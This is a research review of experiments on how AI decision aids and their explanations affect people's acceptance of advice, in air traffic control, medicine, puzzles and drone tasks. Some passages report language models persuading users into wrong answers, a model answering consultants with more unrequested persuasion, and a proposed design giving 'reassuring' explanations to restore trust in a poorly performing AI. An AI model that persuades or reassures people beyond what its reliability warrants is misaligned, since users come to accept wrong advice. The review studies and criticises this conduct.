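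An earlier experiment at Delft also found no advantage in showing more of the automation's reasoning. Jans, Borst and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories*, divided 16 people into two groups. One group used a display that stated the variables behind the automation's reasoning, while the other had to infer them from what was on the screen. The groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration. The group with the explicit display received more short-term collision alerts, and its automation was active for longer.

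The experiment had about eight people per group, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of around one and a half standard deviations. It also compared two forms of transparency, so it did not test the effect of having none. Both displays offered a preview that let people see how far the automation's solution was from their own, but neither group made full use of it, perhaps because they did not want to spend the time.

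### Controllers who preferred the solution without the reasons

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, asked controllers directly whether they wanted explanations. Its aid used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, scores them, and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. It scored each candidate on how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many instructions the controller would have to give. The researchers presented the winning solution in three ways:

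- The "black box" showed the new flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added what the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicting ones in red.
- The storyboard showed the solution as a series of steps. It could also include a less efficient alternative and what the controller would have to do after a delay.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew the one they would use. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results, which came from nine experts with more than ten years' experience each.

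| Experts' average rating (1–5) | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution was easy to understand: easy conflicts | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution was easy to understand: hard conflicts | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Understood why the aid proposed it: easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the aid proposed it: hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
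| Would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The explanations made the solution harder to take in and barely changed how well the experts felt they understood the reasons for it. Hurter and colleagues still concluded that more explanation increases trust and situation awareness. The averages for both were higher with more explanation, but by no more than a third of a point among nine people, and each was measured by a single question about how the experts felt.

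Eight of the nine experts preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. One remarked that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". The experiment gave them at least half a minute, so they were judging how the displays would work in their jobs more than how they had worked in the test. They also had complaints about the design that had little to do with explanation. The coloured areas covered other information, and red on a controller's screen normally calls for immediate action.

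The full test had 11 experts and ten students near the end of their training. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) found that participants understood the black box better than the storyboard (p = .030) and considered it more acceptable than either the storyboard or the heat map. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, so the full test did not confirm the lean towards explanations among the first nine experts. All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. Three students chose the heat map, and some liked it because it left them free to work out their own solution.

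Hurter and colleagues' measure of acceptance combines ratings of understanding, agreement and appeal, so it doesn't record whether controllers carried out the advice. The black box was also fairly transparent, because it showed the smallest distance between the aircraft, the same figure that MAHALO's fullest display added. ARTIMATION therefore can't test whether revealing that figure lowers acceptance, because every participant could see it.

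The interviews fit the idea that controllers judge advice by its distance from their own solution. Experts tended to compare the aid's solution with theirs and treat their own as the standard, whereas students treated the two as equals. Some experts said they would rather move several aircraft a little than penalize one flight heavily, but the algorithm favoured fewer instructions and so tended to move fewer aircraft. A map of the paths it had explored would show these experts that it had considered many options, but not that its priorities should override theirs. One controller was reluctant to use any solution but his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong.

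Participants saw little use for the aid in conflicts between two aircraft, but thought it would be more useful with at least three. MAHALO used only two-aircraft conflicts, so it tested explanations where controllers probably needed them least. Explanations might not do better in harder conflicts, though, because ARTIMATION's participants wanted help there but thought they would have even less time to read the reasons.

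By contrast, a later analysis, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), reports that the heat map made both experts and students more willing to use the system than the black box did. The analysis appears to cover the same 21 people. The heat map also significantly lowered their mental workload, as measured by electrical recordings from the scalp.

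This is hard to reconcile with the earlier report, in which participants of the same ages and from the same school found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033). The two analyses may have used different questions to measure willingness. The lower workload could mean that the map did some of the work for people, or that they made less effort to check the solution. Hurter and colleagues saw a similar split in another brain measure, which they treat as a sign of instinctive approval. It favoured the storyboard among experts and the heat map among students, but none of the differences was significant.

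*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* says that earlier explanations, often based on researchers' intuitions about what users need, had done no better than a black box. Cartocci and colleagues describe a framework in which controllers value explanations mainly when they have to document a decision or when they disagree with the aid. When they already agree with the advice, explanations are often unnecessary and may overload them. Westin and colleagues had expected something similar at the outset. In MAHALO, though, explanations also seemed most likely to reduce acceptance when controllers disagreed with the advice. Both can be true, since a controller may want the reasons for unfamiliar advice in order to decide against it.

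## Can an explanation make people accept wrong advice?

Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice, and researchers have seen signs of this in several recent experiments. The air traffic controllers could compare the aid's solutions with their own. People without a solution of their own depend more on the explanation, which can be convincing even when the advice is wrong.

An explanation can persuade people to accept advice without helping them judge whether it is right. They may take a fluent explanation as a sign of competence, or assume that someone has already checked the advice and skip their own check. They may also have no way to check the explanation. If an aid advises a right turn because it "keeps the flight clear of traffic", the air traffic controller knows no more than before about whether the turn is safe.

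An explanation is more useful if people can use it to check the advice faster than they could work out the answer alone. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone who is told 89 × 97 can check it in under a minute. Similarly, an aid could mark a third aircraft and show how far from it the turn would pass, and the controller could check both against the radar picture. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either alone, because they rarely support this kind of check.

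### People who could not check the answer

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether the same happens with language models when people can't solve the problem themselves. High-school graduates each judged eight answers from a language model to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

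One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation, which was the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The table gives the share of answers each group accepted, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, and the resulting sensitivity.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
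|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five percentage points and of right answers by 14. People who saw the full reasoning could tell right answers from wrong about as well as those who saw arguments for both sides. The two-sided arguments differed mainly in that they didn't make people more inclined to agree. These figures support only part of the paper's conclusion, which is that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong.

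The paper also states that explanations significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its table, this share was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with clearer evidence of persuasion. Each of the 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a language model's prediction. Three quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

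People followed the prediction more often with the neutral explanation than with none (p = .03), but the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .44). An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because people also followed more of the wrong predictions, and in some groups the increase was larger for wrong predictions than for right ones. The extremely persuasive style did not increase agreement any more than the neutral one did.

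These explanations gave participants very little to check. For example, a model might predict that a student passed because they studied five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class. Participants could already see both facts in the table, and neither was enough to determine whether the student passed.

The same pattern appeared when people screened real entries to a competition for social projects, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding explanations made them follow the AI more often, but did not improve their decisions and made them less likely to challenge wrong advice.

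### Picture puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations in two kinds of task, RAVEN puzzles and multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In a RAVEN puzzle, people see a grid of shapes with one panel missing and choose which of eight options completes the pattern.

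In the first of three studies, 27 people answered up to 16 RAVEN puzzles. They answered each one alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation (p = .010). Every participant saw an explanation, so part of that rise may come from having more time to think.

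The other two studies had 20 people in each group. Each person got ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. Cohen and colleagues counted an error as recovered only if the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| RAVEN: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
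| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

(The 57.0% comes from combining the other two figures in its row. The accuracy figures that the paper does give agree with its acceptance and recovery rates.)

For RAVEN, people recovered 13 of 80 errors with an explanation and 30 of 80 with probabilities. This gap is weaker evidence against fluent explanations than it looks, because recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups that had AI help (p = .055). Accuracy did not differ significantly across these groups either, though all four were far more accurate than people working alone, who got 24.6% right.

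Even if the gap is real, the explanation may not have caused it. The two groups got their answers from different AI systems, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each system was right on six out of ten. One system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The probabilities also showed how the system had divided its confidence among all eight options, so a participant who doubted its first choice could see which option came second. The researchers had not adjusted these probabilities to match how often the system was right.

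An earlier version of the paper built its argument on a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations raise confidence and reliance without improving performance, and sometimes make it worse. It also recommended "selective automation", in which the system's answer stands if its first choice is more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and in all other cases the person decides. When the researchers applied this rule to answers from the probability group, accuracy rose to 69.5%.

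The current version drops the paradox and concludes that no form of support works best in every task. It also treats the 69.5% as a benchmark, because no new group worked under the rule. The evidence fits this more modest conclusion better, since the first study showed a rise in confidence but neither RAVEN study showed that explanations reduced accuracy.

On the LSAT, the language model's explanations clearly improved accuracy. People who saw them scored significantly higher than every other group, and higher than the AI's own 60%. It is less certain that the explanations helped them recover from errors, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for recovery and accuracy (H = 22.30), which is unlikely for two different measures. The statistic probably belongs to accuracy, since a similar spread in recovery rates on RAVEN produced a result of only 7.59.

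People outperform an aid when the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they change to wrong ones. Out of every 100 LSAT answers, people who saw the language model's explanations corrected 19 errors and changed between six and seven right answers to wrong ones. On RAVEN, people who saw explanations corrected between six and seven errors and changed between nine and ten right answers to wrong ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show formally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a joint advantage depends on this kind of correction. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are.

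### Telling people how often the AI is right

A decision aid can also show how reliable it is instead of giving reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 participants to judge whether people in a Californian dataset earned more than $80,000. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's suggestion, either alone or with one of the AI's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in the suggestion, or its accuracy on similar people.

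To calculate the last figure, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and used it to sort people into groups. A participant might learn that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for people like this one.

The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four in which the confidence and similar-case figures were low, as they should be when the AI is wrong, and four in which both figures were misleadingly high. The table compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only the suggestion.

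| | Correct decisions | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, figure low | Odds of following wrong advice, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 (not significant) | 1.31 (not significant) |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| With accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

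Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more but did not significantly improve their decisions. A single figure can't help anyone decide which suggestions to reject. The group shown the AI's confidence and the group shown its accuracy on similar cases both did significantly better than people working alone. But the similar-cases group got only one more decision in 40 right than the group shown suggestions alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

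Confidence figures for individual cases improved people's decisions overall, but misleading figures did harm. A high figure on a wrong suggestion nearly doubled or tripled people's odds of following it, while a low figure made them less likely to follow it. These two effects roughly cancelled out across all the wrong suggestions, so the improvement came mainly from people accepting more correct advice. In the uninhabited vehicle task, high confidence labels also made people accept more advice, but the labels brought no overall gain.

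Participants who saw more information did not report understanding the AI any better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about physicians by the same research group, interprets this as a sign that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. But every group with an AI had the same ten practice cases and the same feedback, so exposure can't account for the differences between them.

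The 2025 results contradict the article's claim that similar-case accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Those were the cases in which it made people more likely to follow wrong advice. It may have done less harm there than the confidence figure did, but the difference was not significant.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

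Adding an explanation does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians AI advice on the causes of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

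Newer experiments have often used an AI's own mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), people interpreting X-rays saw the AI's yes-or-no verdict and a heat map of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points. These figures combine the effects of the heat map and the verdict.

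*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent trial. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

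Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (p = .001), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (p = .040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. However, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, similar to the 25–31% among those who saw a single diagnosis.

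Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for this difference (p = .016), but it had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The radiologists don't seem to have judged the advice by the quality of its reasoning either. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, they followed it 94% of the time, slightly more than when both were right (91%). They may have recognized the diagnosis on their own, or the faulty reasoning may have persuaded them. A radiologist who misses faulty reasoning when the diagnosis is right may also miss it when the diagnosis is wrong.

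The list of five diagnoses did worst, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete and discourages people from looking beyond it. But the list's first choice was wrong in seven cases, compared with five for the single diagnosis and four for the step-by-step reasoning, and the additional errors may have been unusually convincing.

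### Tasks in which explanations help

Most of the successes come from tasks where people could compare the explanation with something in front of them. LSAT questions contain the argument that the answer depends on. In the vehicle task, participants could see that the aid had left out the rain. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, asked 4,302 laypeople online to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The participants, who could read the reports themselves, performed better with explanations.

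Explanations that pointed to evidence also helped trivia players. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players answered questions in teams, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But quotations also made them trust a suggestion, and a quotation can make an explanation look checkable even to someone who never checks it. Coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether a suggestion was right.

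Seeing the evidence isn't enough if checking the advice takes as long as solving the problem. RAVEN participants could see the whole puzzle but had to translate a verbal description back into shapes. An earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggests this is why explanations worked better on the LSAT, though they did not test it. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

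Logic questions don't guarantee a benefit either. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment. The language model's explanations may have done better because the researchers asked for a sentence or two on every option. Participants could then compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for each alternative, as the students in Palod and colleagues' experiment could weigh arguments for and against an answer.

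The radiology trial also gave people alternatives, in a list of five diagnoses, but didn't have the same result. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in a fifth of the cases, whereas the LSAT options always included the right answer. The list also gave reasons in favour of each diagnosis, while the two-sided arguments included reasons to doubt the answer.

More accurate AI may not produce explanations that are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues measured how well explanations help readers judge whether an answer is right, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognize from the explanations. Most of the readers were language models, whose judgments agreed only moderately with people's. In a small test with 19 students, explanations of mathematics answers slightly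 lowered accuracy, from 83.6% to 80.9%.

Rewording the explanations or adding statements of confidence did not help, but information from outside the original answer did. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out any inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check.

Asking the same system to defend its answer doesn't provide that kind of outside check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study in which management consultants tried to validate a language model's recommendations, and the model responded with more persuasion, including large amounts of data that nobody had requested. A consultant who keeps asking for reasons may therefore get more arguments for the same wrong recommendation.

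## Do explanations fitted to the individual operator work better?

Fitting explanations to the individual has so far done little to help operators use advice more accurately. The best results come from a tutoring system where students had plenty of time to read, but the researchers did not test whether the same changes would have helped everyone.

"Personalized" can describe four designs. The first matches the AI's advice to the operator's own way of working, as in the air traffic control experiments described earlier. The second fits explanations to a stable characteristic of the operator, such as personality or expertise. The third, adaptable transparency, lets operators choose how much they see. The fourth, adaptive transparency, leaves that choice to the system, which may change the display from moment to moment. Only the first design changes the advice itself, while the others change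 what the operator sees alongside it.

### Letting operators choose what they see

Operators may read the reasons behind advice more carefully when they ask for them than when the reasons are always on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their two 2025 experiments with the uninhabited vehicle task, using an aid that was right on 80% of missions.

In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each. They had six seconds to look over each mission before the advice appeared, and then rated the mission's difficulty. In 50 missions, they next chose between the low-transparency display and the high-transparency one, which had graphs of how the aid had calculated the scores. In the other 100, the computer assigned the two displays equally often and in random order. The researchers labelled each mission low or high risk, and told the students that mistakes on high-risk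 missions would take more off their bonus, which was worth up to 30 Australian dollars.

The students chose high transparency on 39% of missions. They had rated those missions as harder (5.5 out of 10) than those where they chose low transparency (3.9). The risk label made no significant difference. Their hit rate was 91% when they chose the display, 92% when assigned high transparency and 88% when assigned low, but neither the correct rejection rate nor sensitivity differed significantly. They reported a higher workload after the missions with a choice, although there were half as many of those missions.

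The second experiment, with 88 students, dropped the preview and the risk labels. Each student completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 with a choice, in separate blocks. When they had a choice, they started with the simple display and could open the graphs at any time, so they could ask for the reasons only when they doubted the advice. They opened the graphs on 43% of missions. Sensitivity and correct rejections again did not differ significantly, and this time neither did workload. Students trusted the aid slightly more when they had a choice than with low transparency (p = .03), but no more than with high transparency.

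These averages hide large differences between people. In the second experiment, 21 students never opened the graphs and 12 opened them every time, so more than a third in effect had a fixed display. If choosing helps only people who switch, the experiment would have underestimated the benefit. The researchers also couldn't usefully compare missions with and without the graphs, because students tended to open them on harder missions. A cleaner test would show a second group the same displays the first group chose, mission by mission. Any difference between the groups would then come from choosing.

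Difficulty may also be a poor basis for choosing when to look at an explanation. Operators need the reasons most when the advice is wrong, but if the mission looks easy, they have no cause to open the graphs. The Army researchers' recommendation of transparency on demand for aviators depends on operators asking for it when it matters. These students didn't ask for it more often when mistakes cost more, although losing a few dollars is a weak substitute for danger.

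Tatasciore and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people could choose whether to see the extra information, and asked for it on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose may therefore save time compared with making them read everything.

### Warning people who seem to trust too much

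A system can also monitor how people respond to its advice and intervene when they seem to trust it too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with the vehicle task. When participants' trust seemed inappropriate, they saw a message asking them to take their time and check the display carefully. High transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but the message did not, even when added to high transparency.

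An earlier experiment was more successful. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked people to inspect a road for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either left the inspection to the drone or examined the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% once a storm began. Participants who inspected the images themselves were right 80–90% of the time throughout. The screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

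The software inferred over-trust when a participant relied on the drone during the storm at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. It then gave the warning assigned to the participant's group: a red triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea". A fifth group received none.

| | No warning | Written warning |
|---|---|---|
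| Inspected by the participant, good weather | 15% | 17% |
| Inspected by the participant, storm | 22% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′) in the storm | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Correct inspections in the storm | 60% | 72% |

(Here d′ measures how well the person and the drone together told damaged road from sound road.)

People without a warning mostly kept relying on the drone, even though the screen showed it had become unreliable. The written warning changed behaviour and raised d′ (p = .04), but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = .18). *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* nevertheless summarizes the experiment as showing better team performance. The analysis excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they had flown the drone off course and run out of time.

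The two warnings required different responses. Drone operators only had to stop using the automatic inspection, and inspecting by eye was a much better alternative. Participants in the vehicle task had to judge each recommendation separately, and a message to check carefully didn't show them where the error was.

Okamura and Yamada programmed the storm, so they knew when the drone became less reliable than a person. A system in real use would have to estimate its own reliability and the person's. If it could do that well, handing the inspection over to the person might work better than warning them against its advice.

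### A model that estimates trust and workload

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built software that estimates an operator's trust and workload from their behaviour and picks a display to suit them. Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, some with gunmen inside. Before entering each building, they chose light or heavy armour with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. With low transparency, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended which armour to wear. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger it had sensed, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

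The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes from step to step depending on its current value and on what the system does. This state can only be inferred from what the person does.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency |
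| Observations | Whether the participant followed the recommendation, and how long they took to respond |
| Reward | A penalty for the time that the armour decision cost and for the response time |

The software can control only the transparency, because the recommendation depends on what the robot detects. Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people who each used all three displays. People in the high-trust state followed the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it 99.7% of the time.

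Suppose the software expects a participant to be in the high-trust state with a probability of 60%, and the participant follows the recommendation. The probability then becomes:

P(high trust) = (0.6 × 0.979) / (0.6 × 0.979 + 0.4 × 0.003) ≈ 0.998

If the participant rejects the recommendation instead, it falls to about 3%. The software updates its estimate of workload in the same way, treating responses faster than about 1.2 seconds as signs of low workload. It then calculates how each display would probably change trust and workload, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. Later buildings count for less in this calculation.

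The penalty for a decision is the time it costs in seconds:

| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 | 23 |
| Heavy armour | 7 | 7 |

Half of the buildings held gunmen, so a recommendation of light armour was right 70% of the time. Following it took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour always took 7. Someone with no other information should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. Under the model, low trust is therefore better when the robot recommends light armour, and high trust is better when it recommends heavy armour.

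A weight, ζ, sets how much the armour decision (R_T) counts against the response time (R_W):

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

When ζ was 0.50, the software never showed the thermal images, because people took too long to study them. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them to people who were very likely to be in the high-trust state. The images were usually the display most likely to move someone from high trust to low, which fits the idea that transparency can reduce trust by exposing errors.

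Akash and colleagues tested the software in two experiments with 197 new participants, after exclusions. Participants still made the best armour decisions when they saw the thermal images for every building, and they responded fastest with the simpler fixed displays. The adaptive versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, participants made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer.

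A designer can therefore use ζ to choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. But showing the images for a random share of the buildings might produce a similar compromise. The experiments did not include that comparison, so they can't show whether estimating each person's trust added anything.

The model also can't represent the main benefit of the images, which is that people can see for themselves when the robot is wrong. It assumes that a person in the high-trust state is equally likely to follow right and wrong recommendations. Transparency in this model can therefore change how readily people follow recommendations (response bias), but not how well they tell right ones from wrong ones (sensitivity). Trust in the model is also almost the same as acceptance, since one response is nearly enough to determine which state a person is in.

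### What happens when the system misreads the operator

Akash and colleagues' model cannot distinguish someone who studies the thermal images for ten seconds and then follows a sound recommendation from someone who is overwhelmed and eventually agrees without checking, because both responses suggest high trust and high workload. The first participant has relied on the recommendation appropriately and needs the images, but the second may need a simpler display.

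Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose using brain activity, heart signals and eye movements as well. Their conceptual framework would estimate an emergency worker's workload, stress and emotions, infer trust from them, and adjust the explanations. For example, it would give short summaries instead of detail when the workload is heavy. A jump in arousal after the AI acts might prompt it to explain the action, though a firefighter's arousal could also rise because of the fire.

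One of the framework's proposed rules would be risky even if the sensors worked perfectly. When the AI performs poorly, the framework recommends corrective or "reassuring" explanations to recover trust. But operators should trust a poorly performing AI less, and reassurance could lead them to accept more wrong advice.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) has a better goal. It proposes showing explanations that support the AI's answer only when the user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that users will then reject correct advice less often without accepting as much additional wrong advice. But low trust may be justified for that particular answer. Software that chose explanations by how often each person accepted the advice could also learn to persuade that person more effectively without making them more accurate, a risk that the results of Marusich and colleagues already suggest.

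It is hardest to tell whether personalized advice improves decisions when no single answer is correct. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of how an AI's personalized style and use of context affect decisions, examines how far people's initial rankings are from the AI's in choices with several defensible answers. People who move towards the AI's ranking have been influenced by it, but they have not necessarily made a better decision. The same is true of a controller who gives up one safe solution for another on an AI's advice.

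Operators may also find a changing display harder to learn. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, where assigned displays varied from mission to mission, high transparency did not improve sensitivity. In the second experiment, where the displays came in separate blocks, high transparency gave better sensitivity than low transparency in the final block (p = .03). The researchers suggest that mixing the displays may have kept students from developing a consistent way to use the graphs, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Akash and colleagues caution that they fitted their model to people using fixed displays and that it doesn't account for the effect of rapid changes.

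Different displays could cause misunderstandings within a team. If one controller's screen marks the unsafe headings and a colleague's shows only the advised turn, each may assume the other has seen the same risk. A supervisor reviewing an incident would also need a record of what each screen showed.

### Fitting explanations to personality and expertise

Personality and age seem to matter little. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check an AI's decisions about which online comments were toxic. The AI highlighted the ten words that most influenced each decision and showed their weights in a bar chart. The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were linked to how people used, understood and trusted the system.

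Only age and openness to new ideas predicted scores on a test of how the system worked, with older and more open people doing slightly worse. Someone ten years older scored about 0.6 points lower out of 15, and age and personality together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues therefore question whether fitting explanations to such fine-grained characteristics is worthwhile.

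However, the study couldn't test whether different people need different kinds of explanation, because everyone saw the same kind. Patient and impatient people might understand a bar chart equally well, but patient people might learn more from a page of text than impatient people would. The participants also had little experience with AI, so the results may not apply to experts.

The study found that participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores (a correlation of 0.01), but people who felt they understood more also tended to trust the system more (0.20). So a system that simplified its explanations until people said they understood could increase their trust without improving their understanding.

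The ability to control attention may matter more than personality. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants did the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. More transparency made people with better attention control more accurate, but did not help those with poorer control. Showing the second group less might not help either, so they may need the same information in a form that is easier to take in, or more training. The difference may be smaller among professional operators, if their employers already select for attention.

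The strongest case for fitting explanations to traits comes from software that teaches students an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints. The software gives hints, and students can read up to six pages explaining why they received a hint and how the software chose it. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati and colleagues found that students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations available than without, while highly conscientious students learned less. Students low in need for cognition (the inclination to take on hard thinking) paid less attention to the explanations.

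Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, designed a version for students who were low in both traits. It kept the same content but opened the first page of the explanation automatically with each hint, and asked for confirmation if students tried to close it within 27 seconds. Of the 39 students recruited, 23 used this version and 16 used the original, in which they had to open the explanation themselves.

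Students with the new version averaged 34 seconds per hint looking at the explanations, compared with 7 seconds for the others (p = .001). They also felt they understood the hints better, and they learned more. But every student in the experiment had the same two traits, so the automatic page might have helped students without those traits too. To show that the fit mattered, the researchers would have to give the same version to conscientious students and find that it helped them less. The earlier study makes that result plausible, since its conscientious students learned less when they had explanations.

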